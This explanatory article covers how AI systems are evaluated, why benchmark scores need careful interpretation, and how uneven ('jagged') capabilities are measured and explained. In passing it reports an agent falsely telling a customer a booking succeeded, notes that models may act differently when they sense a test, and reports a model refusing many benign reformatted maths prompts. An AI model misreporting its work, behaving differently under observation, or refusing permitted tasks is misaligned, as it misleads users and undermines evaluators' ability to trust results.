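# AI evaluation: why capabilities are uneven and why measurement should come before trust

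## What an AI evaluation is and what it is used to justify

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an artificial intelligence system an input, records what the system does, and applies a rule to decide how well it did. Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models or systems. Each task or question is called an item. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured elevation.

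Benchmark scores now support decisions well outside research. Companies cite them when they release a model. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point to their use in deployment criteria, procurement guidelines and public policy debates. Eriksson's group at the European Commission's research centre expects benchmarks to be central to deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. These decisions therefore depend on how evaluators draw conclusions about a system from a list of test items.

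### One evaluation from start to finish

*τ-bench* (2024), for example, is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps. Here, it reads and changes the business's database.

Someone first has to write the task, such as one about a customer who wants a refund for a lamp. The writer prepares an instruction that specifies who the customer is, what she wants and what she will settle for, so that the shop's policy allows only one outcome. The writer also records the database changes that a correct agent would make. The agent sees neither the instruction nor the recorded changes.

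The task then runs in a harness, the software that presents test tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. Here the harness gives the agent the shop's written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent asks for the order number, checks the purchase and either pays the refund or declines. The harness saves the whole exchange, including tool calls, as a transcript.

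Next, a grader scores the result. In *τ-bench*, the grader is a program that checks the final state of the database and the agent's messages to the customer. Checking the database matters because an agent can report success it has not achieved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that tells a customer her flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

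Anthropic's guide sketches a refund test that uses two kinds of grader. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Programs are quick and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language-model graders handle free text better, though evaluators need to check them against human judgement. Human experts remain the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

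The evaluator then averages the item scores. If item *i* receives a score φᵢ, equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score on a benchmark of *n* items is (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)/*n*. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, a careful evaluator runs each item several times. The developer then publishes the average as a statement about the model, perhaps that it "scores 92% on customer service", without mentioning the shop's policy, the simulated customers, the tools or the settings.

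### Three inferences from a score

People who rely on an evaluation score usually make three inferences. They infer a capability from the score, then performance in a particular use from that capability, and then conclude from that performance that they should rely on the system. A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, and nobody observes it directly. Each inference can fail even when everything before it is sound. A retailer considering letting an AI agent issue refunds because the agent scored 92% on a benchmark could go wrong at any of these steps.

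Even a correctly computed score can mislead. If most of the simulated customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, an agent that refuses everybody will score well without being able to judge a claim. Flawed test items can also mislead. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single settled answer, and that τ-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models. Scores can also understate a model's ability. According to Anthropic, its Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking problem in a successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

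Even a clean set of items leaves a choice about what the average means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark result is always an inference and that evaluators seldom state the theory behind it. Simple averaging fits classical test theory, a model from the psychology of testing, in which

φ = θ + ε.

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε random error, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with θ. Jo and Wilson doubt that this assumption about error suits AI models, whose errors often shift systematically with the wording of a question or the surrounding context. They also show that the choice of theory changes the result. One small open model had the same average accuracy on two tasks, but a method that accounts for question difficulty estimated its ability to be higher on the task with the harder questions.

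*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction between accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Construct validity concerns whether a benchmark measures what its makers intend.

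Even if the retailer's agent can apply a refund policy, it may still do poorly in the real shop. The simulated customers wrote in English, and each had one settled goal. Real customers may write in Japanese, confuse two orders or change their minds halfway through, and the retailer's own policy may contradict itself. *J-tau* gives some grounds for this worry, since earlier versions of τ-bench in other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which produced unnatural conversations. A result that also holds in the setting of use has external validity, and a good score in the simulated shop is not enough to establish that.

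Finally, suppose the retailer runs a trial with its own customers and the agent settles 97% of requests correctly. At 10,000 requests a week, that means 300 mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the mistakes are small overpayments or large transfers to fraudsters, whether staff can reverse them, and how often human clerks go wrong on the same requests. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff made the general point in 2012, in a passage that Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) quote in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that 80% accuracy may satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Even an agent that is right 80% of the time could be quite useful if it only drafts decisions for a clerk to approve.

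### What evaluators test

Evaluation reports often leave unclear whether they tested a model or a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and surrounding software. The retailer's customers would deal with a system, and the parts other than the model matter a great deal. For instance, a cap on the size of refunds limits the damage from a mistake without changing the model.

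A good reason to test models is to compare them fairly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, gave every model the same simple style of prompt because the object of study was the language model, "not a scenario-specific system". It also found that changing the details of the prompt could move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. Those were 2022 models, but the problem remains. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

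A test of an agent is always a test of a system, because the model cannot act without software around it. Anthropic therefore describes an agent evaluation as a test of the model and that software together. Some public bodies go further and consider the setting in which the system will be used. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. Such an assessment is more relevant to the retailer than a score for the model alone, although it costs more and its result will not fully apply to another shop.

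Evaluators also need to decide whether to measure what a system can do, with a capability evaluation, or how likely it is to behave in a certain way, with a propensity evaluation. The retailer might test whether its agent can work out that a purchase falls outside the 30-day return period. An agent that passes this test every time could still often pay the refund when the customer pleads or threatens to complain, so the retailer would need a different test to measure how often that happens.

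To find the upper limit of a capability, evaluators adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance they can, a process known as elicitation. To measure a tendency, they instead need conditions close to ordinary use. These are hard to arrange because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, as the International Network notes.

### The call for a science of evaluation

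Benchmarks began as a narrow tool that buyers used in the 1960s to choose between computers. By 1976 the US government had libraries of mock programs for the same purpose. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a comparable method in the 1980s, with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data and a referee scored their entries, so anyone could see which approach worked better on a task with an obvious practical meaning.

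Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarking went wrong when researchers extended it from bounded tasks to general abilities. Their main targets were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, largely on practical grounds such as licensing. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Yet in 2021 Microsoft presented a better-than-human score on GLUE's successor as a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues wanted to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and to have researchers study broader behaviour by other means, including audits and error analysis.

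HELM tried to address some of the same problems by testing models more broadly and listing what it left out. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the project's core test scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenarios in common. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models under common conditions and raised the figure to 96%. They measured calibration, robustness, fairness and other qualities as well as accuracy. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) judges that HELM is far ahead of standard practice but still falls short of a robust evaluation of capabilities or risks. For example, HELM's coverage of sentiment analysis relied on a single dataset of English film reviews.

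By then several groups wanted more than larger benchmarks. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) drew on the social sciences, which have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly. Weidinger and colleagues explicitly called for an "evaluation science". They want evaluators to have theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and evidence that those results hold outside the test. They also want evaluators to revise their measures based on what happens after deployment, as drug regulators do with reports of side effects, and they want institutions with the money and authority to sustain this work. Ordinary benchmarking mostly lacks these things.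 It produces a ranking on a benchmark that is replaced by a newer one within months.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with drugs has limits. Developers build general-purpose AI for uses they have not specified, so it is harder to say in advance what a test should cover. Jo and Wilson also set out a respectable case for plain benchmarks as engineering tools, which are valuable because they are simple and let developers work quickly. They accept that this use is legitimate, but object to using the same numbers later for claims the tests were never built to support.

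Governments have taken up part of the programme. The International Network, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has since changed its name and turned to the science of measurement. But in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### The central argument

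The case for putting measurement before trust starts from the same gap between a test and a use. In its simplest form it has four premises:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are uneven. A system can do expert work on one task and fail on another that looks easier.
2. Because of this unevenness, success on one task is weak evidence of success on a different one.
3. A benchmark score describes performance on the benchmark's own items under test conditions. It does not by itself establish a capability, reliability (how consistently and predictably a system performs) or fitness for a particular use.
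4. People should rely on a system in a given use only as far as evidence about its performance in that use supports.

The conclusion is that people should measure how a system performs in the intended use before they rely on it there.

The claims about unevenness are empirical and could turn out to be wrong or exaggerated. If performance on a few tasks predicted performance on most others, the retailer could reasonably rely on a general score. The claim about benchmarks depends on how people build them, and much of it would not apply to a test made from the retailer's own refund records. The demand that reliance should follow evidence is a norm, and how much evidence it requires will depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to get the evidence.

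## Uneven capability: definition and measurement

Researchers use "jaggedness" to mean unevenness in what an AI system can do. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs from the pattern in a human population. Under this definition, a model is smooth if it does relatively well where people do well and relatively badly where they do badly, whatever its overall level.

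A weak model can therefore be perfectly smooth. If a model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the human average on every task, it would be worse than most people at everything but have no jaggedness. The retailer from the refund example could cope with such an agent fairly easily, because one test would be enough to predict how poorly it would do the rest of the job.

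Random error is separate from jaggedness, which refers to the differences between tasks that remain after an evaluator averages over many attempts. An agent that works out a return deadline correctly on Monday and gets the same case wrong on Tuesday is inconsistent at a single task. The two are hard to distinguish when a test has few items, because chance alone will make a model's scores differ from task to task.

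Jaggedness is also different from narrow specialisation. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot write a letter. Nobody expects it to, so the gap misleads no one. Jaggedness causes trouble when companies offer a system for general use and it will attempt almost anything users ask.

Some researchers use "jaggedness" more loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of irregularity that go by the name: larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, extra reasoning steps can lower accuracy, and accuracy can collapse once a problem passes a certain complexity. These findings describe how performance changes as one condition changes, whereas the definition that Morris and colleagues use covers only variation across tasks.

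### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec described uneven capability in machines in 1988, before large language models existed. He noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning needed little computation compared with low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In 2020, OpenAI found that GPT-3, an early large language model, handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

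Moravec's paradox still describes robotics reasonably well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. In software simulations of robotic manipulation, the best success rate is 89.4%. Meanwhile, Google's Gemini Deep Think model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

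In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot. They claimed that this boundary runs irregularly through ordinary office work, so two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides. If so, the rule of thumb suggested by the paradox, to expect trouble with perception and movement, is much less useful.

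They tested the claim on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Their working paper appeared in September 2023. *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The model was GPT-4, which is now outdated, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

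The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Without random assignment, the keenest or most able consultants might have chosen to use the tool. One set of tasks, which the researchers judged within GPT-4's competence, involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. The 2023 working paper reported that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, finished them 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those without it.

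Another task asked consultants to make a recommendation to a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but consultants needed details from the interviews to read it correctly. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

This is good evidence that the same model can improve people's performance on one professional task and worsen it on another. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the researchers picked the business case for being beyond GPT-4's capabilities. They also measured consultants working with GPT-4, so the loss of accuracy depended on both the model's mistakes and the consultants' willingness to accept them. A more sceptical group might have lost less accuracy.

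### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to quantify jaggedness. The evaluator first chooses a list of tasks. The list could be based on human cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists group into roughly ten to twenty broad categories. It could be based on practical skills, but catalogues of these are long. The American O\*NET database has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. Or it could be based on what people use AI for, which is informative for policymakers but changes over time.

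The evaluator then converts each score into a distance from human performance. If *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of human scores on that task, the normalised score is

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)).

The fraction on the right is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. The rest of the formula clips extreme values at a limit C, which Morris and colleagues suggest setting to 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result would outweigh all the others. The set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile.

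The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that profile. For *N* tasks with an average clipped score of z̄′,

J = √[(1/*N*) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²].

J is 0 when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it cannot exceed C.

To illustrate the method, Morris and colleagues compare two Google models, both since superseded, on two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, marked out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

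| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% (22.8 points) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, which would put it in roughly the top 3% of contestants if their scores follow a normal distribution. Its puzzle score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02, in roughly the bottom 16% of people. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, or (1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, and J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues, who call the scenario simplified, describe this as Gemini's capabilities becoming smoother.

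### How far the index depends on the evaluator's choices

Two tasks are too few to support a general claim about a model. They cannot show whether a weakness in visual puzzles is a single dip in an otherwise even profile or one of hundreds. Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research. The result also changes easily.

Adding a third task, reading analogue clocks, can reverse the conclusion that Gemini is becoming smoother. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* reports scores of 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 90.7% for people. If we assume that human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, both models fall far below the limit of −3, and clipping gives them the same score. J then rises from 2.05 for the older model to 2.19 for the newer one, even though the newer model is better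 at all three tasks.

Clipping causes that reversal. Without it, the newer model's progress on clocks would count and J would fall slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64. Clipping keeps freak results from distorting the index, but it also discards information about the extremes that make a profile jagged. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using a median-based method, which extreme values affect less.

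The choice of baseline matters just as much. The AIME baseline comes from students who qualified for the contest, and the ARC-AGI-1 baseline comes from a more general group. Morris and colleagues allow for both expert and general baselines, but mixing them in one index makes the mathematics score look lower than it would against the general public. If the average adult solved one AIME problem, with a standard deviation of two, both models would reach the index's upper limit.

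| Tasks and method | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, as published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Two tasks, assumed general-public baseline for mathematics | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Three tasks with clocks, clipped at 3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Three tasks with clocks, no clipping | 3.82 | 3.64 |

Each test's maximum score also affects J. Full marks on AIME give a z-score of 2.50 and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give 1.57, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47. This may explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's apparent smoothness, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two points of a perfect AIME score and had far more room to improve on ARC-AGI-1.

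The index also weights every task equally and ignores the direction of deviations. A chess program with a z-score of 3 on chess and −3 on four other tasks would have a J of 2.4, so J alone does not show whether a system is a narrow specialist or a jagged generalist. For the retailer, the profile would be far more useful than the index, because an agent that is weak at French poetry and one that is weak at reading receipts could have the same J.

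Evaluators also have to choose whether to test the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, though both normally have calculators and search engines. A tool can make up for a weakness in the model. Tools and poor prompting can also make users' experience quite different from the benchmark results, and Morris and colleagues propose measuring this "perceived jaggedness" separately.

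### Examples from 2026

Clock reading is the best-known current example. Stanford HAI's chapter highlights put the top model's accuracy on ClockBench at 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. A more detailed passage in the same chapter gives 50.6% and identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, tested in March 2026. The benchmark has 720 questions on 180 clock designs, and a model must first decide whether a clock shows a valid time. Some questions then require arithmetic with times or conversion to another time zone.

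The size of the errors may be more informative than the accuracy. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* points out that random guessing on a twelve-hour dial would produce an error of about three hours.

Stanford HAI sets the clock result beside the Olympiad gold medal, but the two results come from different models made by different companies. Jaggedness in the strict sense is unevenness across a single model's capabilities. Gemini 3 Pro is a better example because the same model averaged 14.25 out of 15 on AIME and scored 28.9% on ClockBench.

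Results can be just as odd within one model family. On ClockBench's own leaderboard, which predates GPT-5.4, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which do more reasoning, both scored 11.1%. Similarly, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the "thinking" version scored 14.4%. A buyer who assumed that the more powerful version would be better at everything would have chosen the wrong one for reading clocks.

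It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still misread clocks, because no ClockBench score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 appears to be public. The best score was 13.3% when the benchmark came out in September 2025. It almost quadrupled in six months and may well have risen further since. Individual examples of jaggedness date quickly, but Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness itself to last. They accept, however, that it could be an artefact of the present stage and that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weak spots.

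Late-2026 models struggle with some professional work on newer benchmarks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents search a client's records for tax issues that the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%. This is a vendor's own test, since Surge AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. It is also strict, because an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the scoring rubric. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI reported scores of 60% to 90% in evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Evidently, a model can do well on one test of tax knowledge while newer models fail at a fuller version of the job.

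Low scores like these do not establish jaggedness. If human accountants also passed only one attempt in ten, the models would be struggling where people do, and a z-score would show no dip. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* records coding tests on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 40.0% and GPT-6 Astra 28.0%. These scores do not establish jaggedness either, and their margins of error run from 24% to 56% and from 13.3% to 42.0%, so even the order of the two models is uncertain.

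Mathur and colleagues found unevenness on a finer scale, among branches of science. They gave 30 versions of 19 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too close to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics. Differences in question difficulty cannot easily explain why the models were strong in different fields.

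The study also found that stronger models varied more from question to question. This finding is harder to interpret because the score has no upper limit, and a weak model that produces two or three ideas every time has little room to vary. The study has no human scores for comparison, so it shows that models are uneven relative to each other, which is a weaker result than showing they are uneven relative to people.

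### The objection that people are uneven too

A sceptic might reply that all of this applies to people as well. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with spreadsheets, but nobody calls her abilities jagged. On this view, calling an AI system's abilities jagged means little more than that they differ from human ones.

Morris and colleagues concede much of this. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and agree that no single person is equally good at everything, which is why they use the average of a group as the baseline. The group also has strengths and weaknesses, and a model that shares them counts as smooth.

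Their answer is incomplete, because the index is zero for the human average but not for individual people, and a customer deals with individuals. Suppose that scores in mathematics and visual reasoning are normally distributed and unrelated. About 20% of people would then have a gap between the two as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 3% would have one as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Human abilities tend to rise together, though, and with a correlation of 0.5 the shares drop to about 7% and 0.3%. A fair claim that a model is more jagged than people requires comparing its J with the spread of J among individuals, which Morris and colleagues do not do.

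The objection that "jagged" only means "unlike us" is largely correct, but the difference still matters because it can lead people to misjudge what AI can do. People judge strangers from a small sample of their abilities. An employer who sees a job applicant solve a hard equation can safely assume he can tell the time, because she knows roughly which human abilities go together. Morris and colleagues warn that users may judge AI the same way and overestimate a model's weakest abilities after seeing its strongest.

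What people find easy matters less in a decision about one particular use. If the retailer's agent misreads the dates on one receipt in ten, it will pay refunds it should have declined, whether or not a human clerk would have found those dates easy to read.

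## Why capabilities are uneven

If the retailer knew why its agent misreads the dates on receipts, it could better guess where else the agent will fail and whether the next model will have the same weakness. Researchers have proposed four main causes of uneven capability. Training text covers some tasks far better than others. Later training favours tasks with answers that a program can check. Models receive text and images in a form that hides some details, and they sometimes learn shortcuts that fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. One failure can have several of these causes.

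### Uneven training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted from this objective that a model would be more accurate when a task is common in text, when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, and when the input is likely too. The paper predicted this even for tasks that a fixed procedure can solve, where likelihood should not matter.

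A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

We can understand the effect by treating the model's output as a compromise between the evidence in the input and the frequency of words in text. Suppose the coded letters favour a rare word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in the training data. The combined odds then favour the common word by 10 to 1, even though it is wrong.

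Reasoning models reduce this problem without removing it. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to work through intermediate steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. How common a task was mattered much less than it had for earlier models. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common in text, and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, which is rare.

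However, the tests may have been too easy to show a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also generated far more intermediate text for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, even though its accuracy on the two was almost the same.

Developers' choices about data also matter. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's summary of a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cites the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as proof that capability depends on what AI companies put into training. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because companies seldom publish their training data.

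How often a task appears in text can explain only part of why capabilities are uneven. The internet contains far more casual conversation than Olympiad mathematics, yet models have made some of their most impressive gains in mathematics. To explain those gains, we need to look at how developers train models after the models have learned to predict text.

### Training on answers that a program can check

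In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says this method became a major new stage of training in 2025.

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that differences in how easily tasks can be verified produce the jagged frontier of AI capabilities. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Creative and strategic work mostly does not, so progress there depends on weaker methods, such as imitating examples, or on skills carrying over from other tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, likewise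 expects AI to become much smarter at tasks with checkable answers. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasts such tasks with business strategy in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, since nobody may know for years whether a strategy worked.

Karpathy's account depends on how much practice in one area improves performance in others. Toner treats this as an open question in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics problems and others on open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model, a separate network that scores responses according to learned human preferences.

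| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics and half conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

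The results support only part of Karpathy's account. As he would expect, practice with an answer checker improved conversation much less than conversation practice did. But conversation practice improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics practice did, even though it provided no correct answers to learn from. Practice with an answer checker had a clearer advantage on hard contest problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and on a second programming test (61.1% against 56.4%). If the same holds for large models, their unevenness depends a good deal on what developers choose to train on, and a broader mixture would reduce it.

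It may not hold, because the main model had only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and large developers train for far longer. The conversation scores also come from another language model. *Breaking Barriers*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, then trained models on single subjects to see what carried over. Gains were large on tasks similar to the training data but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could vanish when a task required a different pattern of reasoning.

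Clock reading is a problem for the verifiability account. Every clock face has one correct time, and a program could generate and mark millions of them, yet the best ClockBench score in Stanford HAI's report was about 50%. Karpathy's talk suggests that a task has to be checkable and that developers also have to include it in training, since he says users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". This version fits the facts better, but it is less useful for prediction because outsiders rarely know what developers have included.

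### Limits of input

Before a language model processes text, software divides it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the model a number for each. Tasks about individual letters, such as reversing a word, can therefore be difficult because the input does not directly show a word's spelling. Long numbers cause a similar difficulty when the software splits them into several tokens.

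*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the form of a problem matters by rewriting problems from the AIME mathematics contest in 13 ways. One version reversed the letters of every word, and another wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and each prompt explained how to recover the original text. Models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept theirs. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, so its low scores are weak evidence that it couldn't read them.

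Tokens were only part of the difficulty. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several problems in a row, all in normal text, and marked only the last. The open models became less accurate as their own earlier working accumulated. A model that writes pages trying to unscramble a problem may therefore do worse at the mathematics that follows.

Typing errors can have a similar effect, since they turn familiar words into unfamiliar sequences of tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that working step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 arithmetic word problems without typing errors from 42% to 90%. When letters in the text were swapped, its accuracy with the same method was only 70%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is better evidence of the mechanism than of how current models handle typing errors.

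Software typically divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. If this conversion loses the exact position of a line, later reasoning cannot recover it. Toner describes 2024 models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice.

A bottleneck of this kind might explain why extra reasoning did not help on ClockBench, though not why some reasoning versions did much worse. It is unclear from a low score whether a model failed to detect the clock's hands or was trained on too few clocks. Researchers could test this by keeping the image encoder fixed and training the rest of the model on many more clocks. If accuracy then rose sharply, the encoder must have preserved the necessary detail.

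Some information never reaches the model. Toner contrasts a programmer's code, which is already text, with the work of a colleague who manages university grants. The colleague has to use awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call about an exception. The retailer's clerks probably have similar knowledge, and better tokenization will not help an agent with a refund rule that nobody has written down.

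### Surface features and altered problems

A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions had often included one. This shortcut worked on familiar photographs but would fail on a harmless lesion beside a ruler.

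Researchers look for shortcuts in language models by changing details that should not affect the answer. In one problem from researchers at Apple, a boy picks 44 kiwis on the first day, 58 on the second and twice the first day's number on the third. Five of the third day's kiwis are smaller than usual. They still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver that tries to use every number might subtract the five and answer 185. The Yale Review reports that every model the Apple researchers tested did substantially worse when they added such details.

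The GSM-Symbolic benchmark has 50 versions of each of 100 school arithmetic problems, with different names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and suggested that the models had limited ability to reason logically.

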